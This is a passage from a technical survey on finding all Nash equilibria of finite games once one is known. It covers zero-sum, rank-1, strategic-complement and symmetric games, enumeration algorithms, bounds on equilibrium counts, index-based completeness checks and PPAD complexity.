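Facts about the game can give stronger constraints than one that excludes only a single setting. *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) looks for pure equilibria in games where some of the players' choices must be whole numbers. If the solver returns a point that is not an equilibrium because some player has a better reply, we can require that this player earn at least as much as that reply would. This excludes the returned point, and possibly many others, but no equilibrium. If the algorithm stops, it has either found a pure equilibrium or proved that there is none. In tests on games based on knapsack problems, such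 constraints did better than excluding one point at a time.

The same general approach can find several equilibria of a market model. *Multiple Nash Equilibria in Electricity Markets with price-making Hydrothermal Producers* (2018) uses specially designed constraints to map the equilibria of a game in which electricity producers choose quantities.

### When the equilibria form a continuum

If the known equilibrium is on a segment, deflation may keep finding other points of that segment. Croci and Farrell tried deflation on a market model with a continuous line of equilibria. From one starting point, their program found 100 different solutions, all on that line, in about 5.5 seconds, and then failed to converge.

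The 3 × 2 game from the section on components has one isolated equilibrium and a segment of equilibria in which Column 2 has probability *q* between 0 and 1/3. After we deflate the point *q* = 0, the solver could find *q* = 0.1, then *q* = 0.2, and so on, without ever reaching the isolated equilibrium.

Switches avoid this problem in two-player games, because there are only finitely many settings. In this game, one setting gives the whole segment, two more give only its endpoints, and a fourth gives the isolated equilibrium. Once we exclude these four settings, the solver can prove that no others work. But before excluding a setting, we have to record all the equilibria it allows, not just the one the solver returned.

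For two-player games it is enough to record the corners of these sets, which are called *extreme equilibria*. *Perfect and Proper Refinements of All Extreme Nash Equilibria for Bimatrix Games* (2007) starts from a finite list of them, obtained by integer programming, and reconstructs the maximal Nash subsets, including whole segments and polygons of equilibria. It does so by finding the largest groups of corners in which every row strategy forms an equilibrium with every column strategy.

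## Classes of games in which one equilibrium leads to others

The methods so far treat the payoffs as arbitrary numbers. In some games the payoffs follow a pattern that relates the equilibria to one another, and someone who recognizes the pattern can learn more about the other equilibria from a known one.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the column player loses whatever the row player wins. Suppose we know an equilibrium (*x*, *y*) in which the row player wins *v* on average. Neither player can gain by switching strategies, so *x* guarantees the row player an average of at least *v*, and *y* guarantees that the column player loses at most *v* on average.

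Now take any other equilibrium (*x*′, *y*′), in which the row player wins *v*′. If the players use *x* and *y*′, the row player wins at least *v* because of *x* and at most *v*′ because of *y*′, so *v* ≤ *v*′. If they use *x*′ and *y*, the same argument gives *v*′ ≤ *v*. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff, called the *value* of the game. The pairs (*x*, *y*′) and (*x*′, *y*) are also equilibria, because *x* and *x*′ each guarantee the row player at least the value, while *y* and *y*′ each hold the row player to at most the value. This property is called *exchangeability*. The naming game lacks it, because one player's strategy from the first equilibrium and the other's from the second can produce a mismatch.

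Once we know *v*, we can find each player's equilibrium strategies separately. The row player's are the mixed strategies that win at least *v* against every column, and the column player's are those that lose at most *v* against every row. These conditions are linear inequalities, so each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex polytope. Any strategy in one polytope forms an equilibrium with any strategy in the other.

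For example, let both players choose 1, −1 or −2, and let the column player pay the row player the product.

| | Column 1 | Column −1 | Column −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Row −1** | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Row −2** | −2 | 2 | 4 |

In one equilibrium, both players choose 1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, and the value is 0. If the row player's number averages *a*, the row player wins *a*, −*a* and −2*a* on average against the three columns. An equilibrium strategy must not lose on average against any column, so *a* must be 0. The row player's equilibrium strategies are therefore the mixtures of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 0, 1/3). The column player's equilibrium strategies are the same, so the equilibria form a square, and the known one is a corner of it.

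In larger games, linear programming can find the largest and smallest probability that each pure strategy has across all equilibria. The known equilibrium is unique exactly when these two probabilities are equal for every pure strategy. The method is fast because it takes two linear programs per pure strategy.

Listing all the corners can still be slow. Suppose the row player names one of 40 items, which come in 20 pairs, and the column player names a pair. The row player wins 1 if the item belongs to that pair. In equilibrium, the row player must give each pair a total probability of 1/20 but may divide it between the two items in any way. The polytope has a corner for each way of picking one item from every pair, so it has 2²⁰ corners, more than a million, although a few lines of inequalities describe the same set.

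The equilibria of a zero-sum game with more than two players need not be exchangeable. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has one strategy and pays the others' winnings. This doesn't change the equilibria, so if they weren't exchangeable in the original game, they aren't in the new one.

### Rank-1 games

The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell of a zero-sum game. In a *rank-1 game*, the payoffs in row *i* and column *j* add up to γᵢβⱼ, where γᵢ depends only on the row and βⱼ only on the column.

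Against a mixed strategy *x*, column *j* gives the column player λβⱼ minus the row player's payoff, where λ is the average of the γᵢ under *x*. If λ were constant, λβⱼ would be a fixed bonus for column *j*. Subtracting this bonus from the row player's payoffs in that column would make the game zero-sum without affecting the row player's decisions, because the row player does not choose the column.

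We can therefore treat λ as a free parameter and solve the zero-sum game for each value. A solution is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when the row player's average γ equals λ. *Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2010) shows that in the nondegenerate case the solutions for all values of λ form one path of straight pieces. The equilibria are the points where this path crosses the hyperplane on which the row player's average γ equals λ.

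The solutions of a zero-sum game form a single convex set, so the path cannot double back, and no closed loop of solutions can exist apart from it. Either would give some λ two separate sets of solutions. The same construction works for any two-player game, but the solutions may include loops as well as a path. The path still contains at least one equilibrium of the game, though others may lie on the loops.

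The following rank-1 game has several equilibria. The row player names a number *i* and the column player a number *j*, each 0, 1 or 2. The row player earns 2*j*² − (*i* − *j*)² and the column player earns 2*i*² − (*i* − *j*)². Neither player can influence the first term of their own payoff, so each does best by naming the same number as the other. The payoffs add up to 4*ij*, which has the required form with γᵢ = *i* and βⱼ = 4*j*.

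With this choice, λ stands for the row player's average number. Let *m* be the actual average. For a fixed λ, the row player still wants to be close to the column player's average, while the column player wants to be close to 2λ − *m*. Solving these zero-sum games gives the following path, on which *m* changes linearly between consecutive lines of the table.

| λ | *m* | *m* − λ | Equilibrium of the rank-1 game |
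|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Both name 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Both name 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Both name 1 |
| 5/4 | 1 | −1/4 | |
| 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | Both name 1 or 2 with equal probability |
| 7/4 | 2 | 1/4 | |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Both name 2 |

The index is +1 where *m* − λ falls through zero and −1 where it rises, so the signs alternate along the path.

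We can find one equilibrium by bisection, without following the path. The difference *m* − λ is at least zero when λ is the smallest γ and at most zero when λ is the largest. We solve the zero-sum game at the midpoint and keep the half whose ends still have these signs. After enough halvings, the interval contains a single straight piece of the path, and a linear equation gives the exact equilibrium. The number of halvings grows only polynomially with the length of the written-out payoffs. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding an exact equilibrium of a rank-1 game.

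Binary search also works from a known equilibrium. If its index is −1, then *m* − λ is negative just to its left and positive just to its right, so there must be another equilibrium on each side, and two binary searches find them. In the example, we could start from the equilibrium at λ = 1/2 and find those at 0 and 1. If we know two equilibria of index +1, such as those at 0 and 2, there must be one of index −1 between them, which we can also find by binary search. From the index alone we knew that such equilibria existed somewhere, but here we also know where to search for them.

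A single equilibrium of index +1 still does not guarantee that others exist, but testing a few values of λ may reveal one. If we know only that both players naming 0 is an equilibrium, testing λ = 3/4 gives a positive difference, so there is another equilibrium between 0 and 3/4. However, the path could cross the hyperplane twice between two neighbouring test values, and we would miss both crossings.

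Following the whole path finds every equilibrium, but there may be too many to list. As *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* notes, rank-1 games can have exponentially many. For instance, suppose two players each choose a whole number from 1 to *n*. If both choose *i*, each earns 9ⁱ. If they choose different numbers *i* and *j*, the player with the lower number earns 2 × 3ⁱ⁺ʲ and the other earns 0. The payoffs add up to 2 × 3ⁱ × 3ʲ in every case, so this is a rank-1 game. Every nonempty set of numbers is the support of an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture. With *n* = 2, the equilibria are both choosing 1, both choosing 2, and both choosing 1 with probability 3/4. With *n* = 20, there are more than a million.

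If the sum of the payoff matrices has rank 2 instead of 1, the construction needs two parameters. The candidates then no longer lie along a line, so they can't be searched by repeatedly halving an interval.

### Games of strategic complements

A game has *strategic complements* if each player's strategies can be ordered from low to high so that a player's gain from moving up never shrinks when the others move up. Price competition between firms is often like this, because a firm can afford to charge more when its rivals do. According to *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019), a weaker condition is enough for what follows: if moving up benefits a player when the others' strategies are low, it must still do so when they are high.

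Such a game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies. We can find the lowest one by starting everyone at their lowest strategy and letting the players take turns switching to their lowest best response. When one player moves up, the others' lowest best responses rise or stay the same, so nobody moves back down and the process must stop. Starting from the top and using highest best responses gives the highest equilibrium. If the two runs end at the same point, the game has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed.

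These runs are short when the payoffs fit in a table but can be very long when the strategy sets are too large to list. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one pure equilibrium but proves that deciding whether it is the only one is co-NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

Echenique (2007), in *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements*, presented what he calls the first non-trivial algorithm for finding all the pure equilibria. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, describes its steps:

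1. Climb from the bottom to the lowest equilibrium.
2. Pick a player and require them to play at least one step above their equilibrium strategy. Require everyone else to play at least their own. Climb again from the bottom of this smaller game. Do this for each player.
3. Check whether the player who had to move up would rather go back to their old equilibrium strategy. If not, the result is an equilibrium of the full game.
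4. Repeat from each new equilibrium. If the result was not an equilibrium, raise one player's lower limit by another step and try again.

The algorithm finds every equilibrium because all the others lie above the lowest one. In any other equilibrium, at least one player uses a higher strategy than in the lowest, so that equilibrium belongs to one of the smaller games. No equilibrium in that smaller game lies below the point where the climb ends.

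In Olszewski's example, two teammates each choose an effort from 0 to 9. Each earns the lower of the two efforts minus a quarter of the square of their own effort. A player's best response is to match the other's effort up to 2, and to choose 2 if the other's effort is higher. The pure equilibria are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Olszewski lists only the first two, but at (2, 2) each player earns 1 and would earn 3/4 by reducing their effort to 1.

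From (0, 0), we require player 2 to choose at least 1. Player 1 responds with 1, and player 2 would not go back to 0, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium. The same step from (1, 1) leads to (2, 2). If we then require player 2 to choose at least 3, player 1 stays at 2 and player 2 would prefer a lower choice, so (2, 3) is not an equilibrium. The algorithm then raises the limits one step at a time through all 63 combinations above (2, 2) and finds no other equilibrium. In this game it does little better than checking every cell of the table.

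We can avoid most of that work by finding the highest equilibrium first. The best response to 9 is 2, so a run from the top goes straight to (2, 2), and no equilibrium is higher. Olszewski also proposes a two-player algorithm that finds the lowest and highest equilibria in one run. One player starts at 0 and the other at 9, and both respond at the same time. Play then alternates between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Taking each player's lower effort gives the lowest equilibrium, (0, 0), and taking the higher effort gives the highest, (2, 2).

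How much the algorithm saves therefore depends on the game. *Simulations for "Finding All Equilibria"* lists Echenique's timing tests, in which the size parameter *K* went up to 80,000. At that size he ran his algorithm 2,000 times and the trivial alternative ten times, presumably because each run of the alternative took much longer.

Someone who knows an equilibrium in the middle, such as (1, 1), can search upwards from it and, by reversing the steps, downwards. With two players whose best responses are always unique, this finds all the pure equilibria. One of any two equilibria is then always above the other, because player 2's best response cannot be lower when player 1's strategy is higher.

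With more players this can fail. Suppose players 1 and 2 want to match each other, as do players 3 and 4, and player 5 wants to be In only if the other four all are. Searching up and down from the equilibrium in which only players 1 and 2 are In will not find the one in which only players 3 and 4 are In, because neither is above the other. We have to go down to the lowest equilibrium first and search upwards from there.

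If we know both of these equilibria, we can combine them by taking each player's higher strategy, which puts the first four players In and leaves player 5 Out. This is not an equilibrium, because player 5 now wants to be In, but once player 5 switches, we reach the equilibrium in which everyone is In. In general, any two pure equilibria have a lowest equilibrium above both and a highest one below both. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (Ranzato, 2015) calls this structure a complete lattice. It adds that taking each player's higher or lower strategy does not always give these equilibria, which is why the extra step was necessary.

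With 20 matching pairs instead of two, each pair can be In or Out independently, so there are more than a million pure equilibria. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, also finds exponentially many pure equilibria on random networks where people adopt a product once enough of their neighbours have. Here, a step of Echenique's algorithm amounts to making one person adopt and waiting for the resulting cascade to end.

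The algorithm also does not find mixed equilibria. In the effort game, the three pure equilibria are strict, so by the index rule the game must have at least two mixed ones. In one, both players choose 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and in another, both choose 2 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise.

### Games with symmetries

A *symmetry* of a game is a way of renaming the players or their strategies that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Applying a symmetry to an equilibrium gives an equilibrium, because the comparisons in Nash's test are the same except for the names. The equilibria we can reach from a known one in this way form its *orbit*.

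In Example B, we can rename the three players in any order. Suppose we know the equilibrium in which player 1 is Out and the other two choose In with probability 1/4. Swapping player 1 with player 2 gives a second equilibrium, and swapping player 1 with player 3 gives a third. No other renaming gives a new one, so these three form an orbit. The nine equilibria of Example B fall into five orbits.

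| Known equilibrium | Equilibria in its orbit |
|---|---|
| All three In | 1 |
| Only player 1 In | 3 |
| Player 1 Out, the others In with probability 1/4 | 3 |
| All In with probability 1/2 − √2/4 | 1 |
| All In with probability 1/2 + √2/4 | 1 |

If we know one equilibrium of the naming game in which both players mix two of the 20 items, we can find all 190 equilibria of that kind by renaming the items. The game has more than a million equilibria but only 20 orbits, one for each possible number of items in the mix. We can therefore list one equilibrium from each orbit, even though listing every equilibrium is impractical.

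Renaming cannot turn an equilibrium into one from a different orbit. The two totally mixed equilibria of Example B each treat all the players alike, so each is alone in its orbit. Replacing √2 with −√2 turns one into the other, but that replacement is a symmetry of the indifference equations and not of the payoffs.

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that all the game's symmetries leave unchanged. So if interchangeable players use different strategies in the known equilibrium, Nash's symmetric equilibrium lies outside its orbit. The symmetric equilibrium is often easier to find because interchangeable players use the same mixed strategy, which in Example B leaves one unknown probability instead of three.

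Second, all the equilibria in an orbit have the same index, since renaming doesn't affect the calculation. In Example B, the equilibrium in which player 1 is Out has index −1, and so do the other two in its orbit. If all equilibria are regular, at least four others must therefore have index +1, whereas a single equilibrium with index −1 would guarantee only two.

Checking a proposed symmetry only requires comparing payoffs. Finding all the symmetries of a large payoff table is harder, but they are often obvious from the situation the game models.

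### What other games lack

In all four classes, a property of the whole payoff table determines how one equilibrium is related to another. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value and their strategies are interchangeable. In a rank-1 game, they lie in order along a line. In a game with strategic complements, every pure equilibrium lies between the lowest and the highest. In a game with symmetries, renaming players or strategies turns one equilibrium into another. By the sustainability theorem, no local test of a +1 equilibrium can replace such a property.

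Most games belong to none of these classes. A game is zero-sum, has rank 1 or has a symmetry only if some of its payoffs satisfy exact equations, so a random game has any of these properties with probability zero, as with degeneracy. Strategic complements require only inequalities. If the inequalities are strict, a small change in payoffs preserves them, but a large random payoff table is very unlikely to satisfy them all.

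None of the four classes helps with Example A. Its three equilibria are isolated, so they do not form a single convex set, as the equilibria of a zero-sum game do. Its two payoff matrices sum to a matrix of rank 3. A game with strategic complements and only one pure equilibrium has no mixed equilibria. Example A has one pure equilibrium but also has mixed ones, so it does not have strategic complements under any ordering of the strategies. The game is symmetric between the players, but both use the same strategy in every equilibrium, so swapping them leaves each equilibrium unchanged.

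## Listing all equilibria from scratch and checking the list

Some programs list every equilibrium of a game without being given any of them. A known equilibrium saves time only if using it to find the rest is faster than running such a program.

### Two players

In a nondegenerate two-player game, each equilibrium is a pair of vertices, one from each player's best-response polytope, that together have every label. The partner of a vertex must therefore have exactly the labels that vertex lacks. *Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games* (Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm, *lrsNash*, that goes through the vertices of only one polytope and looks for the partner of each. In a degenerate game the partner may be an edge or a larger face, and the algorithm lists its corners.

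In Example A, the row player's polytope has seven vertices besides the all-zero corner. The vertex (1, 0, 0) has the labels Row 2, Row 3 and Column 3, so its partner must have the labels Row 1, Column 1 and Column 2. The column player would then play only Column 3, and Row 1 would have to be a best response. But the best response to Column 3 is Row 3, so this vertex has no partner. Three of the other six vertices have partners, and these pairs give the three equilibria.

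*Support enumeration* instead tries every pair of supports of equal size and solves the indifference equations for each, which took nineteen attempts in Example A. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* compares the two methods for games with *d* rows and *n* columns, where *d* is fixed and *n* grows. The number of support pairs grows like *n* to the power *d*, while the number of vertices grows no faster than *n* to the power *d*/2, with the exponent rounded down.

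| Size of game | Pairs of supports | Vertices to match, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 4 × 20 | 10,625 | 251 |
| 4 × 100 | 4,598,125 | 5,251 |
| 10 × 10 | 184,755 | 4,003 |
| 15 × 15 | 155,117,519 | 341,087 |

The last row gives the largest size that the University of Liverpool's online solver, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, accepts. Gambit's *Equilibrium computation* also describes enummixed, a program for two-player games that is guaranteed to find all the extreme equilibria, including any that Lemke–Howson paths miss.

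Knowing an equilibrium hardly helps lrsNash. The algorithm could start from that equilibrium's vertex, but it can always start from the all-zero corner instead, and either way it still has to visit all the other vertices.

### Three or more players

With more players, the standard method is to search support by support, as the Herings–Peeters algorithm does. Turocy's *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games* (2007) combined Gambit with PHCpack, which uses homotopy to solve the polynomial equations for each support.

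Before solving any equations, his program discards combinations of supports that cannot produce an equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 in Example B are both certain to choose In, player 3 earns 1 from In and 0 from Out, so player 3 cannot choose Out or mix in equilibrium. Such checks reduce the 27 combinations in Example B to 11: the four pure equilibria, the six combinations in which exactly two players mix, and the full support.

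Turocy timed the program on games with random payoffs, using one 2.8 GHz processor. The table shows averages.

| Players and strategies | Supports solved | Equilibria | Other solutions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 2 each | 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 players, 2 each | 55 | 7.3 | 196 | 4.6 seconds |
| 7 players, 2 each | 866 | 34 | 12,538 | 32 minutes |
| 8 players, 2 each | 3,123 | 78 | 106,185 | 14 hours |
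| 3 players, 3 each | 55 | 4.7 | 112 | 1.8 seconds |
| 3 players, 4 each | 910 | 12 | 3,470 | 1.9 minutes |
| 3 players, 5 each | 12,617 | 28 | 94,374 | 1.9 hours |

Computers have become much faster since then, but going from seven players to eight multiplied the computing time by 27. Most of the computation goes into finding solutions that turn out not to be equilibria.

Games from applications can be easier than random ones. Turocy tried a game in which three players each choose one of four effort levels and benefit according to the lowest level chosen. Listing all its equilibria took 33 seconds, compared with almost two minutes for a random game of the same size. He also describes Chen and colleagues' cost-sharing game, in which four players each choose one of 21 levels of demand. Each player has more than two million possible supports, but because of the form of the payoffs, a player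 can mix only two neighbouring levels, and there are 20 such pairs. The program found no equilibrium in which anyone mixes, and Chen and colleagues later proved that there are none.

### How many equilibria a two-player game can have

The naming game with *n* items has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. In the 1990s, Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate *n* × *n* game has more. For *n* up to 3, this follows from the number of vertices. Keiding proved it for *n* = 4, as did McLennan and Park independently. In 1999, von Stengel showed that the conjecture fails for every *n* from 6 onwards, and gave a 6 × 6 game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. The remaining case, *n* = 5, was settled in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2025), where Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel proved that a nondegenerate 5 × 5 game has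 at most 31 equilibria, as conjectured.

The maximum number of equilibria is unknown for larger square games. For large even *n*, *Maximal number of mixed Nash equilibria in generic games* (Hertling and Vujić, 2024) puts it roughly between 0.95 × 2.4ⁿ/√*n* and 0.92 × 2.6ⁿ/√*n*. For a 20 × 20 game, von Stengel's construction gives 9,560,015 equilibria, about nine times as many as the naming game.

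### Equilibria at neighbouring vertices

Two equilibria have opposite index if an edge of the row player's polytope joins their vertices. The proof for 5 × 5 games uses this rule, which also helps someone who already knows some equilibria.

Two vertices joined by an edge share all their labels but one. Their partners have the remaining labels, so they also share all but one, and an edge of the column player's polytope joins them. Moving one player along the first edge and the other along the second therefore traces a Lemke–Howson path, and the ends of such a path have opposite indices. This also holds when one end is the artificial equilibrium, which has index −1.

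Suppose we have found the three equilibria of Example A and want to check that there are no others. The row player's polytope has eight vertices. The artificial equilibrium and the three known ones use four of them, which leaves four to check.

- (1, 0, 0) is next to the all-zero corner, with index −1, and next to (0, 0, 1), with index +1. It would need to have the opposite index to both, so it cannot belong to an equilibrium.
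- (2/3, 1/3, 0) is next to (1/3, 2/3, 0), with index −1, and (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), with index +1, so we can exclude it too.
- (0, 1, 0) is next to two vertices of index −1, so it could have index +1.
- (0, 1/4, 3/4) is next to two vertices of index +1, so it could have index −1.

The known indices already add up to +1, so either both of the last two vertices belong to equilibria or neither does, and we only have to check one of them. The column player's best response to Row 2 is Column 1, and the row player's best response to Column 1 is Row 3, so (0, 1, 0) does not belong to an equilibrium. The other vertex therefore doesn't either, and the list is complete.

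Someone who knew only the equilibrium at strategy 3 could have excluded just (1, 0, 0). The rule also requires knowing the vertices, and finding them is most of the work in lrsNash. Nor does the rule help to find equilibria at neighbouring vertices, because a Lemke–Howson path with the right missing label reaches any such equilibrium in two steps. In a 10 × 10 game, each vertex has only ten neighbours among as many as 4,003 other vertices.

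The rule is more powerful for limiting the total number of equilibria. Counting the artificial one, half have index +1 and half have index −1, and no edge joins the vertices of two equilibria with the same index. A set of vertices with no edges between them is called a *stable set*, so this total is at most the combined size of the two largest disjoint stable sets of equal size. Ickstadt and colleagues call this the *stable-set bound*. In Example A the bound is 6, including the artificial equilibrium, so the game has at most five equilibria. Computing the bound requires only the column player's payoffs, which determine the row player's polytope.

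For 5 × 5 games, they computed the bound for all 159,375 types of polytope with the largest possible number of vertices, 42. The bound never exceeded 32 equilibria, including the artificial one. Every other polytope that can arise has two facets that do not touch, and for these polytopes they applied the bound to the two facets separately.

*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* extends the method to games of other sizes. A 4 × 5 game has at most 17 equilibria, while counting vertices gives a weaker bound of 26. The stable-set bound left 39 types of polytope for one player and 68 for the other that might have allowed more than 17. A computer then tried every way of labelling each pair, almost a billion cases in all, and found none with more than 17 equilibria.

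With three rows, the row player's polytope has at most 2*n* + 2 vertices, so there are at most 2*n* + 1 equilibria. A game reaches this number only if every vertex belongs to an equilibrium and the indices +1 and −1 alternate around every face, which requires every face to have an even number of sides. The paper proves that this condition is also sufficient if we can choose the row player's payoffs. Polytopes with only even-sided faces exist for *n* = 3 and every *n* ≥ 5, but not for *n* = 4, where the maximum is seven equilibria instead of nine.

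### Whether another method can be faster

Here is the paper's 3 × 6 example, with the column player's payoffs. The row player earns 1 for playing Row 1 against Column 1 or 4, Row 2 against Column 2 or 5, or Row 3 against Column 3 or 6, and 0 otherwise.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
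| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The game has 13 equilibria. The table below gives one of each kind, and renaming the rows and columns gives the others.

| Row player | Column player mixes equally | Number of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Column 1 only | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Columns 1 and 2 | 3 |
| (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) | Columns 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| (5/16, 5/16, 3/8) | Columns 3, 4 and 5 | 3 |
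| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Columns 4, 5 and 6 | 1 |

The row player's polytope has exactly 13 vertices besides the all-zero corner, so lrsNash finds an equilibrium at every vertex it tries. For larger numbers of rows, the paper constructs games in which nearly every vertex gives an equilibrium. Its 4 × 100 game has 5,199 equilibria, and a polytope for that size has at most 5,251 vertices to try. If the number of rows stays fixed, the fraction of vertices without an equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

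The paper concludes that no method for finding all the equilibria of general two-player games can be faster than lrsNash. In these games, any method has to list almost as many equilibria as lrsNash visits vertices, and knowing one equilibrium at the start leaves only one fewer to find.

This argument is convincing for a fixed number of rows but weaker for square games. A polytope of a 20 × 20 game can have about 40 million vertices, while the construction above has fewer than 10 million equilibria. The argument also measures speed relative to the size of the game, not the number of equilibria. A nondegenerate zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, but its polytopes can have as many vertices as those of any other game of its size, and lrsNash visits every vertex of one of them. Linear programming finds that equilibrium much faster.

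In the paper's games with four or more rows, the payoffs differ greatly in size and must be extremely precise, or some of the equilibria disappear. Tests on small cases suggest that the number of digits needed for the payoffs grows in proportion to the number of rows, so such games are unlikely to arise in practice.

However, a game can have a long list of equilibria without such precise payoffs. The payoffs in the 3 × 6 game have one digit each. In the naming game they are all 0 or 1, and every vertex except the all-zero corner belongs to an equilibrium. The paper also cites a result by McLennan and Berg that, for certain distributions of payoffs, the average number of equilibria in random two-player games grows exponentially.

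### How many equilibria larger games can have

Hertling and Vujić study games in which every player has two strategies. They show that the maximum number of equilibria in a generic game is between 37 and 65 with four players, and between 185 and 326 with five. They conjecture that the lower number is the maximum in each case. In the games that give the lower numbers, a player's gain from switching strategies is a product with one factor for each opponent. Each factor is zero when that opponent mixes with a particular probability, so a player is indifferent whenever at least one opponent does so. Most games have far fewer equilibria. With eight players, the maximum is at least 62,217, while Turocy's random games had 78 on average.

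For three players, their general bounds give a range from 9 to 16. Gambit's *Sample games* gives nine as the maximum number of regular equilibria. We cannot prove that nine is the maximum just by halving the number of solutions in which two players mix. The third player's choice changes how the other two mix, so there may be one equilibrium in which the third player chooses In and another in which that player chooses Out.

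The index provides a proof for games with only regular equilibria. There are at most four pure equilibria, because no two of them can differ in just one player's strategy. There are at most two totally mixed equilibria. At most six have exactly two players mixing, one for each pure strategy of the player who doesn't mix.

If there are at most two pure equilibria, the total is therefore at most ten. It must be odd, so it is at most nine.

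If there are three or four pure equilibria, each player's two pure strategies both appear among them. Fixing one of these strategies therefore leaves a 2 × 2 game with a pure equilibrium, and if that game also has a mixed equilibrium, the mixed one has index −1. The two totally mixed solutions come from the two roots of a quadratic, so their indices are opposite. Because all the indices must add up to +1, a game with two totally mixed equilibria has exactly one more pure equilibrium than equilibria with two players mixing, which gives at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 equilibria. With one totally mixed equilibrium the limit is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and with none it is 4 + 3 = 7. Example B therefore has the most equilibria possible for a game of its size.

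### Checking a list

An incomplete list is a poor basis for prediction. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* points out that play may converge to an equilibrium that is not on the list. Nash's test shows whether each item on the list is an equilibrium, but not whether any equilibria are missing. If all the equilibria are regular, the sum of the indices can sometimes show that the list is incomplete. Here are five incomplete lists for Example B.

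| Equilibria on the list | Sum of indices | Number missing |
|---|---|---|
| The four pure ones | +4 | 5 |
| The two totally mixed ones | 0 | 7 |
| All except the one where everyone chooses In with probability 0.854 | +2 | 1 |
| Only the one where all three choose In | +1 | 8 |
| The four pure ones and the three with one player Out and two mixing | +1 | 2 |

The first three lists fail the check, so we know they are incomplete. The last two pass. In general, a list fails if an odd number of equilibria are missing, and passes if half of the missing ones are +1 and half are −1. Leaving out some of the nine equilibria, but not all, gives 510 possible lists, of which 125 pass.

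We can make the check stricter by using the game's symmetry. If we first add to each list every equilibrium we can get by renaming the players, only five different incomplete lists still pass. The last two in the table are among them.

Real programs also produce incomplete lists that pass the index check. Turocy obtained two lists of seven equilibria for McKelvey and McLennan's game, one from the global Newton method and one from the older support-by-support program. The indices in each list add up to +1.

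The second program's log was more informative than the indices because it showed that the program never finished the full support, the last of its 11 candidates. The current version in Gambit can report supports where the equations are singular or where it reached its search limit. A list from such a search is complete only if the program has fully solved every support it could not rule out. A quick test for completeness that works for all games is unlikely, since deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a given property is NP-hard (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*).

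A list is also complete if it contains the maximum number of equilibria for a game of that size, such as nine for Example B or 13 for a 3 × 6 game. This test rarely applies, because most games, like Example A, have fewer equilibria than the maximum.

If some equilibria are not regular, we have to add up the indices of components, and the sum does not reveal a missing component of index 0. Turocy gives a 2 × 2 × 2 game by Nau and colleagues with three pure equilibria. Two of them belong to one connected component, which also includes a curve of totally mixed equilibria. The third is isolated. At this equilibrium, player 3 has a strict best response, and if player 3 keeps playing it, players 1 and 2 each earn 1 if both switch and 0 otherwise. As in the similar 2 × 2 game discussed earlier, the isolated equilibrium has index 0. The larger component therefore has index +1, and a list containing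 only that component would pass the check.

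## How hard it is to get from one equilibrium to the next

Every known general method takes exponentially long on some games or may miss equilibria. Complexity theory cannot rule out a better method, but it can show that a fast general method would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

### Paths with one known start

Goldberg and colleagues' proof about Lemke–Howson paths used an enormous collection of points joined into lines. Here the lines also have a direction. There are 2ⁿ points, each labelled by a string of *n* zeros and ones. One short program computes the next point from any given point, and another computes the previous one. An arrow runs from point *x* to point *y* only if the first program gives *y* as the next point after *x* and the second gives *x* as the point before *y*. Every point therefore lies on a path or a loop, or is isolated. We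 know one point where a path starts.

Every path that starts must finish somewhere, so at least one finish exists. The class *PPAD*, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, contains the search problems that we can quickly convert into finding any start or finish other than the known start. If we accept only a finish, we get the class *PPADS*. A finish is also an acceptable answer to the first problem, so every PPAD problem is in PPADS, but nobody has proved that every PPADS problem is in PPAD.

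For a fixed missing label, the Lemke–Howson paths of a nondegenerate two-player game form a graph of this kind. The artificial equilibrium is the known start. The equilibria of index −1 are the other starts, and those of index +1 are the finishes. Finding any equilibrium is therefore a PPAD problem, and finding one of index +1 is a PPADS problem. (Finding the finish of the path from the known start is harder still, since it is PSPACE-complete.)

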